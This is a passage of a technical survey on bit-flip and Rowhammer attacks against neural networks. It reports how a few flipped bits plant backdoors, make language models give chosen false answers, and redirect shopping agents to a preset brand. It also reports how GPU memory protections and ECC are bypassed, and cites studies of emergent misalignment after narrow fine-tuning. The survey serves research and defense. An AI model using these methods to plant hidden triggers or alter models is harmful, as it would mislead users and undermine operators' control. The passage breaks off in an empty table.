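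The trigger also holds far more information than the flips do. In their CIFAR-10 experiments on real memory, Tol and colleagues changed 10 bits in the network and used a trigger patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the picture. With three color values per pixel, the patch contains 300 numbers. The researchers fitted these to the network they were attacking, and an arbitrary patch would not have worked.

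The network also doesn't have to learn anything new for a flip to work. In the example with the cat and the dog, the intact network already had a feature that responded strongly to the trigger, and the altered weight only let that response affect the answer. Nobody counts the training that built the feature as part of the attack.

The attacker also has to find the right bit, and all the attacks on image networks above assume that they can read the network's weights and have some suitable images, for example 128 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rakin and colleagues and 1,024 in OneFlip. Wang, Tang and colleagues relax the assumption about weights in *Tossing in the Dark* (2024), where they plant backdoors in "gray-box" networks, which the attacker knows only in part.

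Flip counts from networks with different number formats are not comparable. When Li and colleagues adapted the Targeted Bit Trojan to a full-precision ResNet-18, it took about 2,050 flips to reach a success rate of 96.9 percent. The original attack needed 84 or 413 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18. The fall from 84 flips to one between 2019 and 2025 therefore reflects a different way of choosing the flip and the trigger, and a different number format, rather than an 84-fold increase in the fragility of networks.

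### False answers from language models

Language models produce text instead of one label, so an attacker has more to redirect and more can go wrong by accident. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that published work has weakened language models' safety refusals with few flips. They aimed instead to change a model's answers to particular questions. The same three researchers had earlier found single flips that reduce a language model's test scores to zero.

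They chose two questions, one about the first president of the United States and one about the highest mountain in the world. After the flips, Qwen3-8B named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and the other two models named John Adams. All three gave Mount Chimborazo as the highest mountain. The question itself acts as the trigger. The table shows the bfloat16 versions and their percentage scores on reading comprehension (DROP), school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (TriviaQA) after the flips.

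| Model | Bits flipped | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 71 | 85 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 67 | 68 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14 | 54 | 75 | 37 |

The 8-bit versions took 4, 7 and 13 flips. These models clearly still work, unlike those that produce gibberish after destructive flips. It is harder to say how much performance they lost, because the main results table has no scores for the intact models.

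It does offer an indirect comparison. After 50 flips by another method, which was not meant to change any particular fact, the same three models scored 61 to 73 percent on TriviaQA. The TFL versions scored 36 to 52 percent, each 15 to 30 points below its counterpart. If the scores are comparable, the intact models could presumably score at least as high as those altered by the other method, so the claim of little or no damage to unrelated answers does not hold for general knowledge. On GSM8K, however, the TFL version of Llama scored higher than its counterpart. The damage may therefore fall mostly on factual recall, which the flips were meant to disturb in two places.

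The evidence for the first condition is also thin. Guo and colleagues report results for only two questions, which is too few to establish a success rate, and they do not report how the altered models respond to many rewordings of them. A model that names the wrong first president might do so for any wording of the question or only for the exact one tested.

A false answer takes more flips to plant when it is less plausible to the model. In Qwen3-8B, one flip was enough for William Henry Harrison, while "Sakiko", a Japanese given name, took 8. Making the model answer both questions with unrelated names took 32 flips instead of 4. It also did more damage elsewhere, with GSM8K falling from 81 to 60 percent and TriviaQA from 48 to 32.

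In the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some such answers start much closer to being chosen than others. At the point where the model would write "George", its raw score was 26.4 for that token, 17.4 for "John" and 10.25 for the first piece of "Sakiko". A model's probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so "John" was about 8,000 times less probable than "George" (e^9), and the start of "Sakiko" was about 10 million times less probable.

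Some failed runs show how easily flips meant to plant a behavior can destroy a model's other abilities instead. In one, Guo and colleagues searched for flips without considering their effect on other tasks. After 50 flips, the DeepSeek model still did not give the two false answers, and it scored 4 percent on GSM8K and 3 percent on TriviaQA.

### Agents that recommend the wrong product

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and can use outside tools, such as a shop's search page. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on six 8-bit models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights on WebShop, a simulated online store.

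The trigger in this study was an ordinary word. When a customer asked for "sneakers", for example, the altered agent would recommend a brand chosen in advance, but it was meant to handle requests without the word as usual. The attack succeeded on 92.6 to 99.2 percent of triggered requests, and the agents scored 90 to 100 percent on requests without the trigger. The Targeted Bit Trojan, which Rakin and colleagues had designed for image classifiers, redirected at most 55.6 percent of triggered requests, and none in one model.

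Image attacks require someone to add a strange patch to the input, but customers type this trigger word themselves. Such a trigger also narrows the meaning of "clean", since someone who often shops for sneakers would often see the altered behavior even though the agent's clean score is perfect.

The clean scores are probably rough. All six are multiples of 5 percent, so Wang and colleagues may have used as few as 20 requests for each model. An agent that handles 86 percent of ordinary requests correctly would still get all 20 right about 5 percent of the time.

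The paper also describes a change that does not affect the final recommendation. When the trigger appears, the agent calls a different shopping service to do its search, but recommends the same product as the intact agent would. The customer cannot tell from the answer that the request went to another company.

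## Whether the flips can be made on real hardware, and what stops them

Most of the experiments so far changed weights in software, where a researcher can flip any bit. But in real memory, only some cells can flip, nearby cells may flip along with them, and many machines repair single errors automatically.

### Rowhammer as a physical effect

DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it, typically every 64 milliseconds in a desktop computer. The memory cells sit in rows, and opening one row to read it causes an electrical disturbance that makes cells in neighboring rows leak a little faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that its bit flips. Roy and colleagues attribute the weak cells to small variations in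 manufacturing. Two chips of the same model can have very different weak cells, but on any one chip the same cells tend to flip again.

Newer memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which the first flip took about 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory but only about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Chip makers responded with a built-in protection that gives the neighbors of heavily used rows an extra refresh. Researchers have still flipped bits in many chips with this protection, including the graphics memory discussed below.

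### What a real attack needs

An attacker using Rowhammer to change a chosen bit of a model must know the weights and run a program on the machine that holds them. The bit must be in a memory cell that can flip, the attack must not cause harmful flips nearby, and the error must remain uncorrected.

An attacker can easily learn the weights of the many models that anyone can download, so Roy and colleagues consider full knowledge of the weights a realistic assumption. Keeping the weights secret makes a backdoor much harder to plant, but it protects less against an attacker who only wants to ruin the model. In the 32-bit image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half of all weights had at least one bit whose flip did serious damage, so an attacker could hit such a bit by luck.

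Running a program on the same machine is a stricter condition. Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't control how often a particular memory row opens. GPUHammer assumes a cloud service that lets several customers take turns on one graphics card while their data stays in its memory. The attacker's data must also be in the same memory bank as the victim's (a bank is a section of a chip with thousands of rows). Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker has an ordinary user account on a shared server, and that the model stays loaded long enough to make the preparation worthwhile. If a company runs its models on its own machines and lets no outsider run code there, an attacker would first have to break in some other way.

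Precise attacks also need a vulnerable memory cell in exactly the right place. Roy and colleagues repeat an estimate from Tol and colleagues that about 0.05 percent of cells, or 1 in 2,000, are vulnerable. At that rate, the chance that ten particular bits in random locations all lie in vulnerable cells is about 1 in 10^33. Attackers usually have some choice of bits and locations, which improves their odds, but a list of ideal flips from a software experiment still rarely works in memory. Tol and colleagues could make only one of the 95 flips that an earlier backdoor required.

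The cell must also flip in the right direction. A cell that can only change from 1 to 0 is useless if the chosen bit is already 0.

The share of 0.05 percent does not hold for all memory. The highest DDR4 rate cited in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or about 0.007 percent of the cells. Roy and colleagues counted pages, which are 4-kilobyte blocks, rather than cells. On three DDR4 modules, they found at least one repeatable flip in 7.1, 36.7 and 60.9 percent of the pages.

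A module with many weak cells makes the right flip easier to find but also produces more unintended flips. Roy and colleagues measured this when they repeated the 8-bit backdoor attack of Tol and colleagues, which aims for at most one flip in each page. The table compares the number of pages with the number of bits that flipped.

| Network | Memory module | Pages attacked | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
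| ResNet-20 | A (fewest weak cells) | 45 | 100 |
| ResNet-20 | B | 50 | 115 |
| ResNet-20 | C (most weak cells) | 48 | 108 |
| VGG-16 | A | 95 | 539 |
| VGG-16 | B | 112 | 3,409 |
| VGG-16 | C | 105 | 3,341 |

On every module, more than half of the flips for ResNet-20 were unintended, as were about 97 percent of those for VGG-16 on modules B and C. An 8-bit network can tolerate many unintended flips, but a single one in an exponent may be enough to ruin a 32-bit network. This is why OneFlip did so badly on some of these modules.

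The last obstacle is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits along with the data so that the memory system can detect changes. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect, but not repair, two. It isn't guaranteed to detect three, and may treat them as a single error and flip a bit that was right. ECC therefore blocks any attack that relies on isolated flips. Researchers got past it in ordinary computer memory, on DDR3 in 2019 and on DDR4 servers in 2025. On graphics cards, it stopped every published attack until August 2026.

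### GPUHammer: eight flips on one graphics card

Most large models run on graphics processors, which have their own type of memory. GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It targeted Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. With ECC switched off, researchers at the University of Toronto tested four of the card's 192 or more memory banks and found eight cells that flipped.

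They then used four of these cells, one at a time, on five image classifiers stored in 16-bit half precision. Each cell always hit the same bit position within a weight, but which weight it hit varied between attempts. The table gives the accuracy in percent after the most damaging of 50 attempts.

| Bit flipped | ResNet-50 | Average of five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.26 | 71.26 |
| Top exponent bit (first cell) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
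| Top exponent bit (second cell) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |
| Fourth-highest mantissa bit | 80.24 | 71.24 |

The abstract reports an accuracy drop of up to 80 percent, meaning percentage points. The models lost over 99 percent of their original accuracy.

Two of the cells destroyed every model, and the other two did almost nothing in 50 attempts. The difference was entirely due to which bit of the weight each cell stored. In half precision, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 65,536, while the mantissa flips here change it by about 6 percent at most.

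An attacker can ruin a half-precision model without knowing its weights, provided that the memory has one cell of the right kind. With the first of the two destructive cells, the average loss of accuracy was 20 percent after two attempts and over 99 percent after eight. Flips on the same card did little harm to 32-bit models, because none of the eight cells matched the position of the top exponent bit in that format. Lin and colleagues expected that a longer search would find one that did.

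The researchers informed Nvidia in January 2025. In July, the company urged customers to turn on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025), which can correct isolated flips like these eight.

### From the graphics card to the host computer

Three more attacks on the A6000, called GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, followed in 2026. They targeted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use, rather than the weights. A wrong entry can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else. In all three cases the attacker then gained control of the host, the computer that contains the graphics card.

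GeForge and GDDRHammer worked only when the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory an attached device can reach. GPUBreach succeeded with the IOMMU on, but error-correcting code (ECC) still stopped all three attacks.

Attacks on page tables do not change weights directly, but they can give an intruder full control of the host. The intruder can then overwrite any number of weights with exact values, without needing a weak memory cell at each chosen bit or risking stray flips. A defense that assumes an attacker can change only a few bits in a model does not cover this case.

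### GPUThor: flips that ECC does not correct

The 2026 attacks before GPUThor produced few flips. The next table gives the estimated number of flips per gigabyte with ECC off, extrapolated from the tested banks, based on figures that Lin and colleagues compiled for GPUThor.

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 |
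| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The GPUThor abstract reports 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks, but these ratios compare GPUThor on the A5000 with the earlier attacks on the A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 150 times as many flips as GDDRHammer and about 7,000 times as many as GPUHammer. Its flip rate on the A5000 approaches the DDR4 rate of 550,000.

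With so many flips, some fall close together. Across four banks on each of the four cards, the researchers found 387 blocks of 16 bytes with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both of the triple ones. Tests of how the cards respond suggest that Nvidia's ECC protects each 16-byte block separately. If so, it could not correct the double flips and could miss the triple ones.

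The team could test this directly only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC enabled on all four cards, which goes beyond the paper.

With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it failed to recognize. Each detected but uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. These errors came about once an hour. Using a typical recovery time from an earlier study of data-center failures, the researchers estimate that the card would lose about 5.5 hours of service a day. For the A5000, they estimate one error every 20 minutes.

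They also gained full control of the host with ECC on, which took about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. The single unrecognized error was enough even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors, 26 of which were suitable, were enough only with the IOMMU off. A similar takeover with ECC off took about a minute in total on each of the four cards.

GPUThor's attacks crash the card or take over the host, but they do not show that an attacker can freely edit weights under ECC. Changing weights directly and silently would take at least three flips in the same 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights. Three flips landed that close together only once in four banks of the A6000. ECC therefore remains a strong barrier to precise flips in a model, though it protects less against an attacker who takes over the machine and then rewrites the model.

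### Which memory flips, and what Nvidia advises

The two Toronto studies found flips in only four products, all of them workstation cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory.

| Memory type | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

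The same attacks failed on other GDDR6 cards, so the type of memory alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. Those cards may have less sensitive chips or better built-in protection that these attacks do not get past. GPUThor tested only one gigabyte of memory on each additional card, so finding no flips is weaker evidence than finding some.

The largest uncertainty concerns data centers, where cards such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with chips stacked in layers. Neither Toronto study produced flips in HBM, and neither reports testing the H100 or any later card with stacked memory. But GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips did flip, after a row was opened about 20,000 times. Newer types, including the HBM3 in the H100 and the GDDR7 in the RTX 5090, have always-on ECC inside the memory chip, which corrects single flips before they can be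 observed. That makes an attack harder, but it also hides how often cells flip, and several flips in one block can still defeat it. Researchers have already produced visible flips in some DDR5 memory, which has the same kind of internal correction.

Server cards from the A100 onward are also better at containing uncorrectable errors, so one user's crash need not stop other users' programs. This reduces the damage from a denial of service but does not help with errors the card doesn't detect.

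Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a network that pools computing for research institutions, the company still recommends ECC on every card that supports it and now recommends the IOMMU as well. Nvidia also advises customers to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how they share cards among users, and choose data-center products where they need higher assurance. OSG adds that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself" and that a new driver cannot fully fix a hardware fault.

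According to the guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route from the card to the host. It may not block the route completely, because GPUBreach and one version of GPUThor gained control of the host with the IOMMU on.

### Changing a loaded model without Rowhammer

Rowhammer is one of several ways to alter weights in memory. Galil and colleagues also list malicious software with full system privileges, compromised firmware, attached devices that can write to memory directly, and tampering with a processor's voltage. Some of these routes can change a whole file of weights as easily as one bit.

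In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration from this broader group, carried out in partnership with Nvidia. Lyngaas (2026) first reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. One example involved altered weights, according to International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). Eclypsium's report explains that operators usually verify a model before they load it. Once the model is in memory, a component with enough privileges can change its weights or the instructions that guide it, and the earlier check will not detect the change.

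It is unclear how many weights Eclypsium altered, or whether it used Rowhammer. The attack the company describes does not need Rowhammer, because a privileged component can write to memory directly. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that a loaded model can differ from the file its operator approved. It is not evidence that a few flips can change a chatbot's answers, or that an ordinary user could make them.

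The IOMMU can prevent a compromised device from accessing most of the host's memory, but it does not protect against software that already has full control of the host.

### Correcting errors and removing weak cells

ECC corrects the flips an attack depends on, but on the A6000 it takes up about 6 percent of the memory, or 3 of 48 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues also measured a loss of up to 12 percent in memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3 to 10 percent in machine-learning programs. These drawbacks help explain why ECC is off by default on such cards and why some cloud providers let customers disable it.

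Stronger codes can correct several errors in a block but need more storage and bandwidth. ECC also counts corrected errors, and a sudden rise can alert an administrator to an attack in progress. However, if the code misidentifies an error, the count does not record it correctly.

A more basic solution is to stop the cells from flipping. Newer memory standards include methods that count how often each row is opened or give the chip more time for extra refreshes. GPUThor (Lin et al.) recommends these methods, but they require new hardware, and their overhead on graphics cards is largely unexplored.

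Roy and colleagues tested a defense for existing machines that finds the memory pages with weak cells and never stores weights there. On module B, this raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-20 from about 85 percent to 91 percent. The backdoor's success rate fell to 62 percent in the 8-bit network and 49 percent in the 32-bit one, the same rates the trigger achieves without any bit flips.

Keeping weights off every weak page would rule out 7 percent of module A but 61 percent of module C. Roy and colleagues' attack, ROBBIN, used only 18 to 130 pages, so they suggest avoiding just the pages with the most flips. They have not tested this against an attacker who switches to the next-worst pages. The defense also relies on a complete map of the weak cells, and a stronger attack can expose more of them, as when the count on the A6000 jumped from 16 to 114,488 flips per gigabyte.

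### Keeping users apart

Isolation stops the attacker and victim from sharing memory, which the attack requires. One Nvidia feature divides a card's memory among several users so that their data are never in the same bank. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode reserves whole cards for one customer. According to the GPUHammer paper, either would block its attack on another customer's model, though the researchers did not test attacks against either one.

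The later attacks weaken this protection. In the GPUThor experiment with ECC on, the attacker was the card's only user and the victim was the host computer. Reserving a card for one customer does not protect the host if that customer is the attacker, so cloud providers need to protect the host from the card as well as customers from one another.

### Checking weights while the model runs

An integrity check computes a short summary, or checksum, of the weights and compares it with a stored value. It can detect a flip after it happens, so that the damaged model doesn't stay in use. Rowhammer changes only the copy in memory, so reloading the model file restores the original weights.

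The check has to examine the copy of the model that is running. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit that first reloads the model from disk will find clean weights, because reloading overwrites the flipped bits. Checking a signature on the model file also misses the flips, because they don't change the file.

Repeated checks take time because each one must read all the weights, which occupy 14 gigabytes in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. A damaged model can still give wrong answers between checks. An attacker who controls the host might also be able to disable the check or alter the stored checksum, so this protection is best suited to isolated memory faults. GPUHammer mentions checksums among the defenses others have proposed but does not evaluate them.

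### Limits on values

Another option is to limit the harm from exponent flips by rejecting weights or activations outside their normal range. GPUHammer's destructive flip would turn a half-precision weight of 0.02 into about 1,311, and a simple limit on the size of weights would catch it. Integer storage has such a limit built in, which is why 8-bit networks withstand random flips so well.

Such a limit cannot catch a sign flip, which leaves the size of the weight unchanged. It also would not stop the flips that Guo and colleagues selected to stay within each layer's range. Just one of those flips was enough to reduce a language model's score to zero. The limit would mainly force attackers to choose their bits more carefully.

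Limiting activations is also harder in language models, because many of them depend on super activations thousands of times larger than the typical value. A low limit would damage the model even when no bit has flipped. A high limit, or one set separately for each position, might let these activations through and still catch an error on the scale of 10^38. A tighter limit seems more practical in image classifiers, which don't depend on a few enormous values in the same way.

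### Extra protection for the most sensitive bits

If only a few weights are critical, protecting those may be enough. A real system could shield a weight with a stronger error-correcting code, or keep several copies of its sign bit and take a majority vote. Galil and colleagues tested selective protection on image classifiers. They used their own ranking to choose which weights to shield, then let a different method, the Bit-Flip Attack of 2019, make up to ten flips among the rest. The table shows the percentage of its accuracy that each network lost.

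| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87 | 58.83 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87 | 39.08 | 1.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30 | 40.51 | 0.21 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90 | 99.80 | 44.30 |

Protecting 250 of ResNet-50's weights more than halved the damage, and protecting 250,000 almost eliminated it. Two extra copies of 250,000 sign bits would take only about 63 kilobytes. At least against this attack, that gives much more protection per added byte than ECC for the whole memory.

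The paper overstates the result in two places. It says that protecting 1 percent of the weights nullifies the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44 percent of its accuracy. It also says that protecting 0.001 percent halves the damage to ResNet-18, but the reduction was about a third. On MobileNet-V2, a compact network with about 3.5 million weights, the smaller level of protection covered just 30 weights and made almost no difference.

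Galil and colleagues also tested defenses that others had proposed, and these worked less well. One of them, DeepNcode, stores each weight in a longer, redundant form so that a decoder can repair small errors. Another multiplies the stored weights by a constant and divides by it again when the model runs, which reduces the effect of some faults. A third uses networks whose weights have only two possible values. The researchers report that their sign flips fully or largely overcame the defenses they tried. With the scaling defense, accuracy fell by as much as it did with no defense.

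Selective protection has not had a comparable test in language models, and there is reason to expect it to work less well there. Protecting only the published super weights would leave other dangerous bits exposed, such as those Guo and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Protecting 1 percent of an 8-billion-weight model would cover 80 million weights, which might well include all the dangerous bits, but only if the ranking places them in that 1 percent.

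## Whether a small change in weights implies a small change in behavior

Developers often test a model, train it a little further, and then have to decide how much of the testing to repeat. One argument for repeating very little of it has two premises:

1. The updated model differs little in its weights from the tested model.
2. Models that differ little in their weights behave alike.

If both premises are true, the updated model behaves like the tested one. Engineers rely on something like premise 2 whenever they compress a model. Evans and Tanner (2026) note in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* that compression is generally assumed to change the weights only slightly, and the outputs by a correspondingly small amount.

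The argument is valid only if "differ little" means the same thing in both premises. A developer who measures the difference by counting altered weights in premise 1 can't rely on a version of premise 2 that holds only for the Euclidean norm.

### How much an update changes

Developers mostly update language models with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning, which lets it write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of the weights in ten models.

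Zhu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the count on newer models with a more careful method in *The Path Not Taken* (2025). Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19 percent unchanged. The 92 percent figure comes from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which the 8 percent that changed is still about 2.5 billion weights.

Many of the other weights stayed the same only because of rounding. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.02 can change only in increments of about 0.00012, so rounding erases much smaller adjustments. When Zhu and colleagues used larger training steps, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The number of altered weights therefore depends partly on the storage format, and an update that alters billions of weights can still have a small norm.

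### Which versions of premise 2 fail

Premise 2 is false if "little" refers to the number of weights or bits changed, because flipping one exponent bit can ruin a model. That flip isn't a counterexample if "little" refers to the largest change to any single weight or to the norm of the change, because it makes the weight enormous.

The single flips that Guo and colleagues kept within a layer's normal range are harder to dismiss as counterexamples to the claim that a small change in weights implies a small change in behavior. The comparison with 7,000 larger weights showed that the super weight in Llama-7B is a counterexample by all four measures.

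The sign-flip results of Galil and colleagues support the same conclusion. Many networks kept working after 100,000 random sign flips, while two flips destroyed ResNet-50's performance. The 100,000 flips are the larger change by norm, unless the two weights flipped in ResNet-50 are more than 200 times the typical size.

One version of premise 2 is true. As long as all the numbers stay finite, a network's output scores vary continuously with its weights, so for any particular input, a small enough change in the weights barely changes the scores. It is difficult to find out how small that change must be.

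### Guaranteed distances

Evans and Tanner give a lower limit for classifiers. Let γ be the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the next highest score. Let L be the most that the scores can change per unit of change in the weights. A change d can alter the network's answer only if

γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean norm. Any change with a norm below γ / (√2 × L) is therefore safe for that input.

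One test of the limit used a single image and a ResNet-18 deliberately trained to misclassify certain images after pruning. The margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, which gives a safe distance of about 0.0032. The next step was to prune more and more of the network.

| Weights pruned | Norm of the change | Within the safe distance | Margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | Yes | 2.55 |
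| 12% | 0.0135 | No | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | No | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | No | −2.83 |

The limit held, but it was very cautious. A weight change four times the safe distance did not affect the margin, and the answer changed only when the norm of the change reached nearly 30 times the safe distance. The gap arose because L describes the most damaging direction among millions, and pruning moved the weights in a different direction.

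The Lipschitz constant L is hard to compute exactly, so a common shortcut is to multiply together the maximum amplification of each layer. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) points out that this product grows exponentially with the number of layers, which makes the problem worse for deep networks. If each of 30 layers can at most double a disturbance, the product is about a billion, although a real disturbance would rarely be doubled by every layer.

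Evans and Tanner avoided the shortcut by estimating L from the slope at the original weights. Their estimate is tighter but gives a weaker guarantee, because a strict guarantee needs the steepest slope anywhere between the old and new weights. The result also covers only one image. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and sometimes the top two are almost tied, which makes both the margin and the safe distance close to zero.

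### Typical changes and selected changes

Someone could still defend premise 2 as a claim about typical changes, without guaranteeing it for every change. Random sign flips are mostly harmless, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose safe behavior depends on a small number of directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to many weights at once. They prove that a small update in a random direction will almost certainly do little harm. If a model with 7 billion weights has 100 sensitive directions, on average only one part in 70 million of a random update's squared length lies along them.

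The harmlessness of random bit flips is good evidence that a weight update is harmless if the update resembles a random one. But training moves the weights in a particular direction because that direction reduces the training error, just as an attacker picks a bit because flipping it does damage. Both changes are selected for their effect, so the harmlessness of random flips is weak evidence about an update from training.

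A defender of premise 2 can answer that the counterexamples are also unlike ordinary training, so they don't show that training a model on ordinary data has similar effects. Removing a super weight makes a model produce gibberish, which any developer would notice, rather than leaving it capable but with a new pattern of behavior. The backdoor flips did leave the models capable, but researchers found them by deliberately searching for bits that would have that result.

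That objection is correct, but training is also a search, for lower error on its examples. Bit flips can't show whether that search also produces unwanted behavior elsewhere, so the evidence has to come from training itself.

### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K's school math problems, adjusting only a handful of numbers. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved after training.

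| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen numbers in bfloat16 take up 26 bytes, less space than this sentence. They can have such a large effect because each one controls a great many weights. For each weight matrix W that the method adapts, the new matrix is

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

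The matrices U, Σ and V are computed from W and capture its strongest patterns, while the P matrices are random. Training changes only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. In a simplified case, a single number v multiplies a fixed pattern with 4,096 rows and columns. Raising v from 0 to 0.1 shifts nearly all of the 16.8 million weights in the weight matrix, each by a tenth of the corresponding entry in the pattern.

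The "13 parameters" in the title are thus not 13 altered weights, so the experiment is not a counterexample to the version of premise 2 that counts weights. The number of parameters also doesn't determine the norm of the update, because doubling all 13 values doubles the norm. The experiment does show that a very short description can specify a large change in behavior. A developer who hears that an update trained only 13 parameters can infer almost nothing about how much the model has changed.

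The size of the improvement is also uncertain because it depends on the baseline. In another table, Morris and colleagues list a score of 88.2 percent on the same test for the model before training, a figure taken from earlier work. After 13 numbers were trained on harder problems, the model scored 91.8 percent. From the 88.2 percent baseline, the gain is under 4 points instead of 15. In the lower baseline, the model may have lost points for how it formatted its answers, which a little training could easily correct. The gains on harder tests are more convincing. On MATH-500, the score rose from 64.6 to 74.6 percent, and across six tests, training the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

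Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models responded much less, barely improving with fewer than five trained numbers and reaching only 85 percent with 500. The researchers mention that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. A tiny update probably works best when the model is already close to producing the behavior, much as a backdoor flip uses a feature that the intact network already has.

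Subramanian and colleagues compare this success with their own failure to train thousands of large weights in isolation. They argue that the fixed matrices coordinate the change across a whole layer, whereas isolated weights move independently of their neighbors. Consistent with this, Evans and Tanner found that changing the label of one data point in a small ten-layer network took a smaller total change in the weights when they retrained several layers together than when they retrained only the first.

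Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the size of an update does not determine its outcome, but the figures they cite support this poorly. The weights moved by 8.19 percent on average in the failed training and by 0.15 percent in the successful LoRA training. The smaller change was the harmless one, as premise 2 would predict, and the two figures come from different matrices.

### Unwanted behavior from narrow training

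The mathematics experiment produced a behavior its researchers wanted, but other studies have found broad changes that would not obviously result from the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a very small form of LoRA. They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. The adapter is one column and one row of numbers, whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 14,000 matrix, training these 19,000 numbers shifts 70 million weights. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The share of harmful answers rose sharply soon after training began.

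Rao and colleagues nevertheless doubt how robust the effect is. At first, about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to realign the model and even protect it against further bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

The trained model gave bad answers to innocent questions, but on a standard test that asks for help with harmful tasks, it was not much more willing to help than before training. A developer who repeated only that test after the update could have missed the change.

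The training data in that study was harmful by design. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) included answers to chemistry questions that people had written for ordinary purposes on a public forum. The researchers used LoRA to train models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Training on either set made the models' answers to general questions score as more harmful, and the downvoted set had the larger effect. Across the study's datasets, misalignment usually grew as the training error fell. Zhang and colleagues caution that a model may just be losing parts of its earlier safety training, a less striking failure than acquiring a new character.

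Springer and colleagues measured that kind of loss directly. They fully fine-tuned two small models on various datasets and gave them 520 harmful requests. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
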